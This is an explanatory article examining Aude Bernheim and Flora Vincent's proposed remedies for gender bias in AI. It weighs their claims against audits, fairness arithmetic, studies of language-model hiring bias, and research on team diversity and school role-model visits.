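# Aude Bernheim's proposed remedies for gender bias in artificial intelligence

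## What problem did Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent set out to solve?

Aude Bernheim (born 1989) is a French microbiologist. She and fellow microbiologist Flora Vincent wrote *L'intelligence artificielle, pas sans elles !* ("Artificial intelligence, not without her!"), a book on sexism in artificial intelligence (AI) published by Belin in March 2019. The book is about gender bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats or represents women and men that disadvantages one group. Bernheim and Vincent argue that AI systems absorb this bias from the society that produces them and then spread it, but that people can also use AI to promote equality.

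Bernheim and Vincent both built their careers in biology, not AI research. Bernheim studied agricultural engineering before she turned to molecular biology, according to Collège de France's *Aude Bernheim*, and she has spent most of her scientific life studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. Institut Pasteur's *Aude Bernheim* records that she ran a laboratory at Inserm, the French national institute for health research, and moved it to the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 2023. She still leads it, according to her publisher's notice for *Mille milliards de vies invisibles*, her book about bacteria, which came out on 15 October 2026. Vallee Foundation's *Aude Bernheim, PhD* also lists her as a member of the French president's scientific advisory board. Vincent's field is marine microbiology, and FCCIHK's *Dr Flora Vincent*, a profile from the French chamber of commerce in Hong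 Kong, mentions her work on giant viruses in the sea.

Bernheim uses AI as a tool. In April 2026 her team published a paper in *Science* on bacterial defence systems. The Institut Pasteur reports that the team trained models to recognise the signs of bacterial defence genes and ran them on more than 32,000 genomes. The models identified 478,206 new protein families with a predicted role in defence, and the team confirmed 12 new defence systems by experiment.

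Bernheim began campaigning at about the same time as she began research. In the second year of her master's degree, she and Vincent won a European competition for videos about women in science. Bernheim says in Inserm's *Aude Bernheim* that the project showed them how big the issue was. In 2013 they founded WAX Science (What About Xperiencing Science), a non-profit that works against gender stereotypes in science. Both also joined the orientation committee of the Laboratoire de l'Égalité, a French association that has campaigned for equality at work since 2010. The 2019 book is part of "Égale à Égal", the association's series with Belin.

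### How a system learns from examples

The book defines an algorithm as a description of a task in a series of elementary instructions and logical operations. Atelier Croc en Jambe's *Des Elles pour le Numérique* (2021), the booklet of a comic-strip exhibition in Bordeaux, quotes the passage. A person writes every instruction in a conventional program, whereas in machine learning a person supplies examples, the training data, and the computer derives its rules from them.

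A program that sorts CVs, for example, can learn from old CVs, each paired with the company's decision to offer a job or reject the applicant. In a simple version, the program gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to score a CV. It then compares the score with the company's decision and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the weights settle, and the program can score CVs that were not among the examples. Nobody specifies what makes a good engineer, and the weights only record which words went with job offers in the past.

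Amazon ran a pilot of such a tool. Bernheim and Vincent write in a 2019 article for *Hommes & Libertés*, the magazine of the French Human Rights League, that in 2015 the program was found to mark down CVs for technical posts if they contained the word "woman". Onisep's *L'intelligence artificielle, avec elles !*, a careers-guidance sheet that names the book as its source, explains that the training data covered Amazon's recruitment from 2004 to 2014, when the company hired almost only men for technical jobs. Words that suggested an applicant was a woman therefore seldom appeared in successful applications, and the program favoured men. Its designers had not anticipated this. The French accounts are all second-hand (the Bordeaux booklet takes the case from Isabelle Collet's 2019 book *Les oubliées du numérique*), and they don't specify how large the penalty was or whether any real applicant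 was denied a job because of it.

The word "woman" on a CV is a proxy, a variable that carries information about gender even when the data has no field for gender itself. Deleting the "sex" field would therefore not have fixed Amazon's tool.

Pay records can cause the same problem. The *Pacte pour une intelligence artificielle égalitaire entre les femmes et les hommes* (2020; "the Pact"), a programme that the Laboratoire de l'Égalité published after the book, describes a system that has to set an employee's salary. Ten years of records show men earning more than women with identical CVs, so the system proposes more for men. It reproduces an unfair practice even though every figure in those records may be correct.

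### Four routes for bias

In the Hommes & Libertés article, Bernheim and Vincent trace bias to four points in the making of a system, starting with data that do not represent the people who will use the product. Their example is a face-recognition program that learns from a database in which 90% of the faces are men's, and so will tend to make more mistakes on women's faces. More pictures of women should help with that, but in a case like Amazon's, more CVs from women whom the company had turned down would only have reinforced the bias. The Pact therefore asks developers both to fill the gaps in their databases and to correct associations in the data, such as "captain" and "genius" with men or "secretary" with women.

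The second route runs through the goal. Somebody has to turn a wish in ordinary language into a formula, and Bernheim and Vincent illustrate the difficulty with an algorithm that must select the best student in a class. Does "best" mean the highest mark in the final exam, the highest average over the year, or the most progress? If it means a mixture, in what proportions? Suppose a class has three candidates, with marks out of 20:

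| Student | Final exam | Yearly average | Progress over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 14 | +2 |
| B | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 11 | +7 |

Each column has a different winner. Adding the three columns puts A first with 34 points, ahead of C with 32 and B with 31. Counting progress twice puts C first, with 39 points to A's 36. Counting the yearly average three times puts B ahead of A, 63 to 62. The marks are the same in each case, and better data would not settle which formula is right. Bernheim and Vincent call such choices political and social, and they worry that the people who make them have no training in spotting stereotypes, including their own.

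The example shows that a choice exists, but a choice produces gender bias only if women and men differ, on average, in what the formula rewards. That condition is easy to meet in hiring, where an employer who defines the best candidate as the one with the longest unbroken career will rank many mothers lower without having thought about gender.

Once the program runs, its developers must decide whether it is good enough. Bernheim and Vincent say that no algorithm is perfectly fair, so developers have to set thresholds and trade off acceptable error rates, speed, and how well the program works on other populations. (People also disagree about what should count as fair.) A single overall threshold can hide poor accuracy for one group. For example, if a program is tested on 1,000 faces, 900 of them men's, and gets 99% of the men and 80% of the women right, it scores 97.1% overall and passes a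 95% threshold. If its users were half women and half men, the same program would score 89.5% and fail.

The last route is the reuse of code and datasets, which programmers share freely. Bernheim and Vincent credit this sharing with making practice in the field more uniform and easier to reproduce. But it also lets habits go unquestioned. A team that borrows a skewed database, or a compromise that another team made for its own purposes, also takes on the error, often without checking its consequences. Sharing could also spread corrections, and the Pact relies on this when it proposes labels for balanced databases and free access to them.

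### The claims behind the remedies

Bernheim and Vincent connect the way AI systems go wrong to who builds them, arguing that too few women do. In *Artificial intelligence, not without her !*, an undated set of slides, they report that women hold about 12% of jobs in the digital sector outside marketing and communication. One slide asks whether a sexist field necessarily produces sexist AI, and much of their case depends on the answer.

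The Hommes & Libertés article tells the story of a white engineer of about thirty who writes a face-recognition program, tries it on himself, his colleagues and his friends, adjusts it, and declares that it works. In 2016 Joy Buolamwini, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that one such program struggled to identify her face, and went on to show that it performed better on white men than on dark-skinned women. The same year an official website rejected the identity photograph of Richard Lee, an engineer born in Taiwan, on the grounds that his eyes were closed, although they were open. Bernheim and Vincent write that perhaps one Buolamwini and one Lee on the development team would have been enough for somebody to suggest a wider test.

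That "perhaps" is justified. The story makes it plausible that a mixed team notices some failures sooner, especially those that appear as soon as a team member tries the product. It fits Amazon's tool less well, because the fault lay in ten years of records and a woman on the team would still have had to know where to look. Bernheim and Vincent seem to recognise this limit, since they say the debate has to move beyond the absence of women and bring sex and gender into the design of the technology. The Pact is less cautious and calls the absence of women one of the key reasons for sexist algorithms.

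Then comes the optimistic claim, that AI can be a lever for equality. The slides divide it in two. AI can serve as a diagnostic tool that measures inequality, and here Bernheim and Vincent point to a Google project on gender equality in films. It can also generate equality, and for this they cite a *Wired* article on using AI to repair Wikipedia's shortage of articles about women. From there they arrive at "encoding equality", their proposal to write an equality goal into a system. They list four applications:

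- recommending as many women as men for a given job
- ensuring equal salaries
- a detailed diagnostic tool for gender equality in the workplace, with solutions to match
- rewriting whole texts in gender-neutral form

These are ideas for systems, without results, and they differ a lot in difficulty. An employer could impose an equal number of recommendations immediately by adding a rule after the program ranks candidates. Equal pay first requires somebody to decide which jobs and which employees are comparable, which raises the best-student problem again. The lever is also a fairly small part of Bernheim's case. In her 52-minute recorded talk, *Artificial intelligence, not without her!*, she spends about seven minutes on it and fifteen on the shortage of women.

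Based on this diagnosis, Bernheim and Vincent recommend that developers check their data and algorithms and compare the results for women and men. They also want researchers to consider gender from the design stage, an approach called gendered innovations that Bernheim and Vincent associate with Londa Schiebinger of Stanford University. Their examples in Hommes & Libertés come from outside AI: testing a drug's side effects on female as well as male mice, planning bus routes with travel data for each sex, and building crash-test dummies that are not all modeled on a 70-kilogram man. They recommend that companies diversify their teams and that education reach both girls who might enter the field and engineers already in it. The Pact presents its technical measures first because they can bring quick results and few people know of them, but it makes training the priority and says technical fixes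 are unlikely to last without it.

### Who wrote the Pact

The article and the slides are credited to both Bernheim and Vincent, and the talk is Bernheim's. According to the AI news site ActuIA, the Laboratoire de l'Égalité set up a working group with Bernheim and Vincent after their book appeared, bringing in experts, associations and companies, in particular the carmaker Renault and the energy company Engie. The group presented the Pact at an online conference, where Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, called on everyone in the field to put it into practice.

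Muriel Garnier, who ran the association's AI programme, led the work. Annie Batlle, who directed the series in which the book had appeared, drafted the text. Bernheim and Vincent, representing WAX Science, come first in the list of contributors, followed by a few other individuals, twelve associations and the association's own team. The Pact also acknowledges Microsoft's support, and cites the company's training schemes and recruitment target for women as good examples.

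Because many people contributed to the Pact, its wording is not always what Bernheim would choose. The summary of her talk opens with the sentence "Algorithms are macho", whereas the Pact states that AI has no sexist prejudices and that human beings do. Both trace the problem to the same source, and they differ mostly in tone. Some of the Pact's measures, such as a gender-neutral voice for digital assistants and easier finance for start-ups founded by women, have no counterpart in the article or the slides. These measures are good evidence of what was in a programme Bernheim helped to shape, but weak evidence of her own views on those subjects.

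## Can checking data and algorithms remove gender bias?

The technical remedies form a procedure that a team can follow from planning a product to selling it. Bernheim and Vincent describe some of the steps in their own texts, while others appear only in the Pact.

| Step | What the team does | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Asks whether the product reaches women and men, and whether it affects them differently | Hommes & Libertés, the Pact |
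| Data by sex | Collects separate figures for women and men | The Pact, with an example in Hommes & Libertés |
| Correction of data | Fills gaps and corrects stereotypes | The Pact |
| Equality goal | Writes equality into the system | Bernheim and Vincent's slides, the Pact |
| Test | Compares results for different groups | Hommes & Libertés, the Pact |
| Repetition | Corrects the system and tests it again | The Pact |
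| Audit and label | Opens the whole production chain to a check and earns a "fair AI" label | The Pact |

The design questions come from gendered innovations. Hommes & Libertés gives the example of laboratory mice, which react differently to male and female scientists, so a researcher who doesn't record who handled the mice could mistake that reaction for the effect of a drug. The Pact adds the example of heart disease, whose symptoms differ between women and men. Doctors base their diagnoses on samples of men, so emergency departments make tragic mistakes with women. Changing an algorithm later won't help much if nobody has recorded women's symptoms.

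More data can close some gaps. Fewer than 20% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to the Pact, and volunteers in a project called Les sans pagEs write the missing ones. IBM asked large numbers of employees to speak sentences to its speech-recognition system so that it would learn from many pitches and accents.

For the equality goal, the Pact lists questions for developers: whether they can encode equality in this case, whether the data includes people's gender or the system could infer it, and whether the rule belongs inside the model or should be applied to the results afterwards. Developers then write the goal as a formula, compare the results for women and men, work out why they differ, and repeat the process until the output is "neutral" or non-discriminatory.

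In *Algorithmes*, Bertail, Bounie and colleagues (2019) distinguish a neutral algorithm, which gives a faithful picture of reality, from a fair one, which makes no distinction between people on grounds the law protects, such as gender. By these definitions, the Pact's salary tool would be neutral but unfair. The developers therefore can't know when to stop until somebody chooses a fairness criterion, a measurable condition that a system must meet to count as fair.

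The audits and the label both depend on criteria that the Pact leaves open. Under the Pact, an auditor would establish who did what, and which databases, coding standards and platforms they used. The label would certify databases, algorithms or whole organisations, and buyers could require it in their calls for tender. Suppliers' own assurances are a poor substitute for clear criteria. Research from 2020, which *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reviews, found that vendors' claims to have reduced bias often don't match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

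### Why no algorithm is perfectly fair

Bernheim and Vincent accept that the criterion for fairness is a matter of choice. In Hommes & Libertés they cite Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has explored 21 definitions of a fair algorithm, each part mathematical and part political. Their slides give the example of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

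In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Both criteria were reasonable, but the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. When such rates differ, a program that makes mistakes cannot have both the same error rates and equally reliable scores for the two groups.

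The dispute was about race, but the same arithmetic applies to gender. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are suitable according to the company's records. A tool accepts 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, whatever their gender.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
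| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 10 | 16 |
| Total shortlisted | 50 | 32 |
| Suitable share of the shortlist | 80% | 50% |

The tool makes errors at the same rate for both groups, yet it shortlists more men, and a shortlisted man is more likely to be suitable. Suppose the company wants equal numbers and cuts the men at random to 32. About 26 of those men are suitable, so only about 51% of suitable men now pass, against 80% of suitable women. On the list, 80% of the men are still suitable, against 50% of the women, because a random cut removes suitable and unsuitable men in about the same proportion. Even a tool that made no mistakes would shortlist unequal numbers, with 50 men and 20 women.

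All of this assumes that the records are right. Suppose instead that 50 of the women were suitable but past managers recognised only 20 of them. The tool accepts 16 of those 20 and six of the other 30, whom it treats as unsuitable. That means 22 of the 50 suitable women pass, or 44%, compared with 80% of suitable men. An audit that relied on the company's records would find nothing wrong. The random cut would bring the groups close together, with 51% of suitable men and 44% of suitable women accepted. Whether equal numbers are unfair or correct an earlier unfairness depends on how far the records can be trusted, which the tool's output can't show.

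### Proxies and the Apple Card

The Pact uses the Apple Card to illustrate the effect of a proxy. When customers complained that the credit card gave women lower limits than men, Apple denied any discrimination, saying that gender was not an input to the model. According to the Pact, the algorithm granted women less credit because they had used less in the past.

That could happen, but the Apple Card case is weaker evidence than it looked in 2020. On 23 March 2021, New York's financial regulator reported that it had found no evidence of sex discrimination in how Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, assessed applicants, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Fair Lending*. The regulator had examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics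 had comparable outcomes. The regulator did fault the card's customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive.

The Pact therefore presents the case as settled, although the later investigation found no violation. However, the investigation did not rule out proxies in a broader sense. Comparing women and men with equivalent credit characteristics shows whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but not whether women have weaker credit characteristics because of older inequalities in pay or lending. Linda Lacewell, the head of the regulator, said the inquiry was a reminder of continuing disparities in access to credit, as quoted in American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says*.

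### What audits have found

In the classic success, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released better versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of those women. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public exposure helped.

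These products are long out of date. The task was also unusually easy to audit because the researchers knew the right answer for every photograph, whereas recruitment decisions rarely have a right answer to check against.

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2023) encountered that difficulty in *Équité dans les recommandations d’emploi*, an audit of an experimental program that recommends vacancies to job seekers. They worked with France's public employment service, which was not using the program. Their data covered 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million vacancies and 285,000 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022. The program learned from past hires to rank vacancies by how likely they were to lead to a job, and its inputs did not include gender.

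The job a person actually got was among the program's top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men, so by its own measure the program served women slightly better. But the jobs it recommended to women paid about 2.3% less, offered 2.9 fewer hours a week and were less often permanent than those it recommended to men. Although gender had been left out, a separate model could predict it from a job seeker's other characteristics with 88% accuracy.

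Those gaps may not be unfair, because some job seekers ask for shorter hours or a shorter commute, and a useful program should take that into account. Bied and colleagues therefore compared women and men with similar qualifications and stated preferences. Among job seekers with close enough counterparts of the other gender, the pay gap shrank from 1.6% to 0.4%, leaving about a quarter of it unexplained. The gaps were also no larger than those between the jobs that women and men had applied for themselves, and the gap in working hours was smaller. These results are reassuring if the aim is to avoid making inequality worse, but less so for anyone who thinks that a preference for short hours often reflects who looks after the children.

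To correct this, the team then trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the recommendations, and penalised the first model whenever the guess was right. Even a light penalty cut the unexplained gap in weekly hours from 0.70 to 0.10. The share of women whose eventual job appeared in the top 20 fell from 36.6% to 36.1%, and the share of men from 33.3% to 32.9%. A penalty a hundred times heavier did not reduce the hours gap further and lowered accuracy more, especially for women, whose figure fell to 34.8%.

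In this case, a small correction therefore had little downside, but a large one was wasteful. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner result from a similar method. When the researchers removed gender information from the program's representations of 12 million vacancies and 900,000 CVs, the pay gap in its recommendations disappeared.

### When language models favour women

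Recruiters now also use large language models, which learn from large amounts of general text and are then trained further in how to respond. Unlike Amazon's tool, which favoured men, these models often favour women.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models real American entry-level job postings and pairs of invented candidates who were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. They asked each model whether each candidate should get a phone interview, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The study is good evidence that an employer can infer little about one model's bias from another's, but weak evidence of a trend over time, because it included only one model from 2023. *Gender Bias in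 LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that David Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions also found a preference for women in nearly all of them.

A model can favour women at one stage and penalise them at another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real CVs under different names. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs, yet most of the models offered women lower pay. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar overall and reached 11 cents in the worst case. Neither telling the models to be fair nor asking them to explain their decisions reliably helped.

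*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that such instructions can work in simple tests but fail in realistic ones. When the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture, or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, race and gender gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates. Where gaps appeared, they favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so auditors have to compare outcomes, as the Pact recommends, rather than rely on explanations.

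Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internal activity. They averaged a model's activity on texts about men and on texts about women, treated the difference between the averages as a "gender direction", and shifted the model's activity to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for race. The gaps usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. An employer that rents a commercial model normally can't make this change itself because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

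An audit that checks only average scores can also miss differences in how a model treats groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used by Malt, the Paris-based freelance marketplace where the researchers work. They had it score 172,800 pairings of invented software developers and projects, in French. Gender made very little difference to the average score, but the model gave the same signs of competence different weight for different groups.

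### What this means for a 50/50 rule

The Pact proposes that recruitment software supply 50% women's CVs and 50% men's. If equal numbers of equally qualified women and men apply, this rule would help women when the employer uses GPT-3.5. With most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested, it would shift places from women to men. That may be fair, but most supporters of the rule probably don't intend it.

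Applicants are also rarely split evenly between men and women. Around 90% of the full-stack developers on Malt have male first names. If 90 men and ten women applied for a job, a shortlist of five men and five women would include half of the women and fewer than 6% of the men. An employer might still want that, particularly if it distrusts its own records of who is suitable, but it should know that it would be shortlisting women at a much higher rate than men.

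A model can also choose women as often as men and still steer them towards lower-paid jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between an equally qualified "Mr X" and "Ms X". The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%. For the model with the lowest share, swapping the order of the two names raised it to 99.9%, so a single test can be unreliable. When the researchers adjusted every model to choose women half the time, five of the six still steered women towards jobs that paid less, by 9 to 84 log points, or roughly 9% to 57%.

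Bernheim and Vincent's proposal to recommend as many women as men "for a given job" is safer than the Pact's wording, because it would prevent a system from balancing women in low-paid posts against men in high-paid ones. But a fixed rule is still crude. It is easiest to defend when the applicant pool is fairly balanced and there is good reason to distrust past judgements of women. Otherwise an employer would do better to measure the gap in its own system first and correct that.

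### Does correcting the output leave the cause in place?

Correcting a shortlist changes who gets an interview, but not who studied computing, who took a career break or what the company pays the people it hires. People may also ignore corrected advice. Bied and colleagues point out that job seekers might not accept recommendations that differ from their own choices about where to apply.

Bernheim and Vincent answer that AI can also measure inequality. The Pact suggests using it to compare how long women and men speak in the media or in meetings, and to count the women in particular posts. This is a sensible use of AI, because an association that campaigns for equality needs figures, and timing thousands of hours of broadcasts by hand would be impractical. But it only partly answers the objection, since somebody still has to act on the results, for example by inviting more women onto a programme.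 The measuring tool also needs an audit, because it may have to guess from a voice whether the speaker is a woman.

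## Would more women in AI make its systems fairer?

Bernheim and Vincent also want to change who builds AI systems. Their story of the engineer who tests face recognition on himself and his colleagues suggests that someone like Joy Buolamwini or Richard Lee on the team might have caught the fault. In their slides, they quote Buolamwini's explanation that people who code a system build their own view of the world into it, so the system is limited if their view is.

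Isabelle Collet (2020), a specialist at the University of Geneva in the inclusion of women in computing, gives Apple's assistant Siri as another example. Siri could tell a heterosexual man where to pay for sex, but it could not find information for a victim of domestic violence. A woman on the team might well have asked about help for victims.

The case for more women in AI combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that mixed teams notice more faults, which researchers can test. The second is that women deserve equal access to the work. The Pact says AI is a growing field with well-paid jobs, and Collet, quoted in Onisep's *La place des femmes dans le numérique*, calls the shortage of women unsatisfactory on grounds of social justice as well as economics. This claim would hold even if women's code were no fairer than men's. The third, made by Bernheim and Vincent,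 is that all developers need training to spot stereotypes. If so, hiring women won't be enough unless they are trained, and training men will also do some good.

### The programmer experiment

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether bias comes mainly from the people who write the code or from the data they use. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. Around 80% were taking an intensive course at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers.

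Each of them had to write a program that predicts a person's score in a maths test from the biographical details on a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people. The researchers could check every prediction against the person's real score from an international survey of adult skills. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender. In total they examined 8.2 million predictions.

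The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed | None |
| Representative | None |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Skewed | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct a skewed sample |

"Skewed" here means that the sample left people out in a way that was not random. An employer has the same problem if it knows only how the people it hired performed.

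Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data causes most biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to financial incentives when their data was good. The researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. They also found none for engineers from ethnic minorities, or for those who showed little bias in a psychological test about gender and careers.

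Mixed groups did have an advantage. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while a man's and a woman's tended to make different ones, so averaging a mixed pair's predictions gave better results. If two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, some of the errors cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about 7 points. If their errors are identical, averaging changes nothing. In general, the average's typical error is 10 × √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, so a correlation of 0.6 would leave an error of 8.9 points.

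This gain in accuracy isn't necessarily a gain in fairness. If both programs underrate women by five points, their average will too.

The results on training are mixed. The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most who were given it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The Pact calls for compulsory courses on AI and gender inequality, and this experiment suggests such courses should end with a practical test.

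The experiment is the best evidence on the question because of its random assignment and known answers. It counts against the idea that women write fairer code simply because they are women. But it doesn't quite test the Buolamwini story. The engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their programs afterwards, so nobody could suggest testing a program on somebody else. Buolamwini tried a program on herself and discovered that it could not find her face, but a single trial like that would not reveal a gender gap in predicted maths scores.

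### Do mixed teams notice more?

Some people who work on AI think so. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. Two described how teams of women and men had uncovered assumptions in a program's logic, such as defaults based on men's experience. Another recalled that having a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also identified homogeneous teams as a possible source of bias, but stressed that diversity goes beyond demographics.

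These accounts come close to what Bernheim and Vincent have in mind and make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how often it works. De Souza Santos and colleagues relied on what people said about their own teams and did not measure whether the finished systems were fairer.

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software students to set priorities for 24 possible features of a bank's loan system. Eight promoted fairness, eight put it at risk, and eight were neutral. Pairs with at least one LGBTQIA+ member rejected 5.23 of the risky features on average, against 4.29 for the other pairs. But the other pairs gave top priority to more of the features that promoted fairness, 2.21 against 1.69.

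The title overstates these results. The sample was too small for significance tests, and the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because that characteristic happened to divide the pairs fairly evenly. They did not compare women with men.

A larger body of research looks at how well mixed teams work in general, and some of it is encouraging. *Gender and Performance in Collaboration* (Coveney, Bago d'Uva and García-Gómez, 2025) reports that when an economics course paired students at random, all-male pairs earned clearly lower grades than mixed pairs. However, all-female pairs also earned higher grades than all-male pairs, so the mixture may not be what helped, and the assignments had nothing to do with fairness.

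Some bias is also hard for any one person to notice. In a survey for *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents recognised that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered such bias, and 37% were unsure. A woman can easily tell when a website rejects her photograph, but not when a program marks down her CV, because she never sees how it scored a man with the same CV. More women on a team should therefore help most with faults that one person can see, while finding the rest still requires comparing results across many users.

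It also matters which jobs women hold. The Pact notes that women do most of the "click work" behind AI, such as labelling thousands of pictures a day of lamps, armchairs or angry faces so that programs can learn from them. The work is repetitive and badly paid, and it gives women no say over the product. One of the Pact's targets is therefore to have 50% women within three years in all the strategic bodies of AI development, including research bodies, steering committees, bodies that validate systems and ethics committees.

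The Pact adds that people need not be AI experts to sit on a regulatory committee. That makes the target much more achievable than parity among programmers, because it doesn't depend on how many women graduate in computing. The target date, three years after publication, would have been 2023. In 2022, women held only 22% of leadership posts in the French Tech 120, a group of start-ups, according to *La Femme Invisible dans le numérique*, a report by France's High Council for Equality (Pierre-Brossolette, Alberti and colleagues, 2023). Leading a company isn't the same as sitting on an ethics committee, but the figure suggests how far the sector was from parity.

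### Education and working conditions

To get more women into programming, Bernheim and Vincent have to start with young people. Their association, WAX Science, tries to interest them in science without gender stereotypes. The Pact calls for schools to teach all children to code, to encourage girls in particular, and to steer more of them towards the computing option in the last years of high school. Teachers would learn about computing and equality, and careers advisers about AI and gender bias.

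According to Bernheim and Vincent's slides, 56% of women in technical jobs leave the field, twice the rate for men. If that is right, recruiting more women will achieve little unless companies also give them reasons to stay. The Pact asks employers to review their recruitment and promotion, publish pay figures, appoint someone responsible for equality, and make training on sexism and harassment compulsory, backed by sanctions. Sexism is also a problem before women enter the workforce. The High Council's report found that 35% of women on digital courses had experienced sexist behaviour.

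The Pact offers three success stories:

- Simplon, a network of coding schools, has 36% women among its learners. The Pact credits a recruitment goal of 30% to 50% women, along with women-only information sessions and preparatory courses.
- INSA Lyon, an engineering school, has nearly 40% women in its computing programme. The Pact attributes this to the welcome they receive and to equal recruitment into the school's preparatory classes.
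- Carnegie Mellon University in the United States changed its curriculum after studying what motivated girls, and added catch-up sessions and a support network. The dropout rate after two years fell from 60% to 10%.

These are the Pact's own claims, and it gives no references or comparison groups. Each school also took several measures at once, or chose its students differently from its neighbours, so the figures can't show which measure worked. Still, they make it hard to argue that the shortage of women in computing is inevitable.

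### What happened when women scientists visited schools

There is much better evidence for one popular measure, role models. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in 98 high schools in the Paris region during the 2015/16 school year, described in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The trial involved 19,451 students in either the first year of high school or the last year of the science track.

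Within each school, the researchers chose half of the participating classes at random to receive a one-hour visit from a woman scientist. The 56 visitors were either young researchers or scientists employed by L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme. They talked about their careers, took questions, and showed two short videos about science jobs and gender stereotypes. Girls and boys attended together.

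The visits had no detectable effect on which track first-year students chose. The share of final-year girls who went on to selective STEM courses rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 11%. The share who enrolled in mostly male STEM courses, such as computing, physics and engineering, rose by 3.4 points, from 17%. A final-year class had about 16 girls, so this is roughly one more girl for every two classes visited, a large effect for a one-hour visit. The L'Oréal foundation helped to pay for the study, but the enrolment figures come from official records.

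The effect was concentrated among girls who were already good at maths. The visits barely changed girls' confidence in maths and did not change their taste for science or their exam results. The visits seem to have worked by making science careers look more attractive to girls who could already have chosen them.

The visits also had an unintended effect. Students became less likely to believe that men have more aptitude for maths but more aware that women are scarce in science, and some looked for a reason. The share who agreed that women don't really like science rose by 10.1 points among first-year boys, from 19.8%, and by 5.6 points among girls, from 15.7%. More students of both sexes also came to believe that women face discrimination in science jobs, which may well be true but is unlikely to attract anyone to those jobs.

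Breda and colleagues found that the most effective visitors gave a positive picture of scientific work without dwelling on the shortage of women. This matters for anyone using Bernheim and Vincent's material in schools, because Bernheim's talk spends a long stretch on the shortage. That emphasis makes sense for managers or policymakers but could be counterproductive with sixteen-year-olds.

### Isabelle Collet's objection

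In slides on education, Collet (2020) doubts that measures aimed at girls address the cause of the problem. She accepts that they help individual women in a system that disadvantages them, but argues that they also require women to match the standard of successful men, leave that standard unquestioned, and shift responsibility for discrimination onto its victims. She also argues that being aware of a stereotype does not remove its threat, and that stereotypes are a consequence of inequality rather than its cause.

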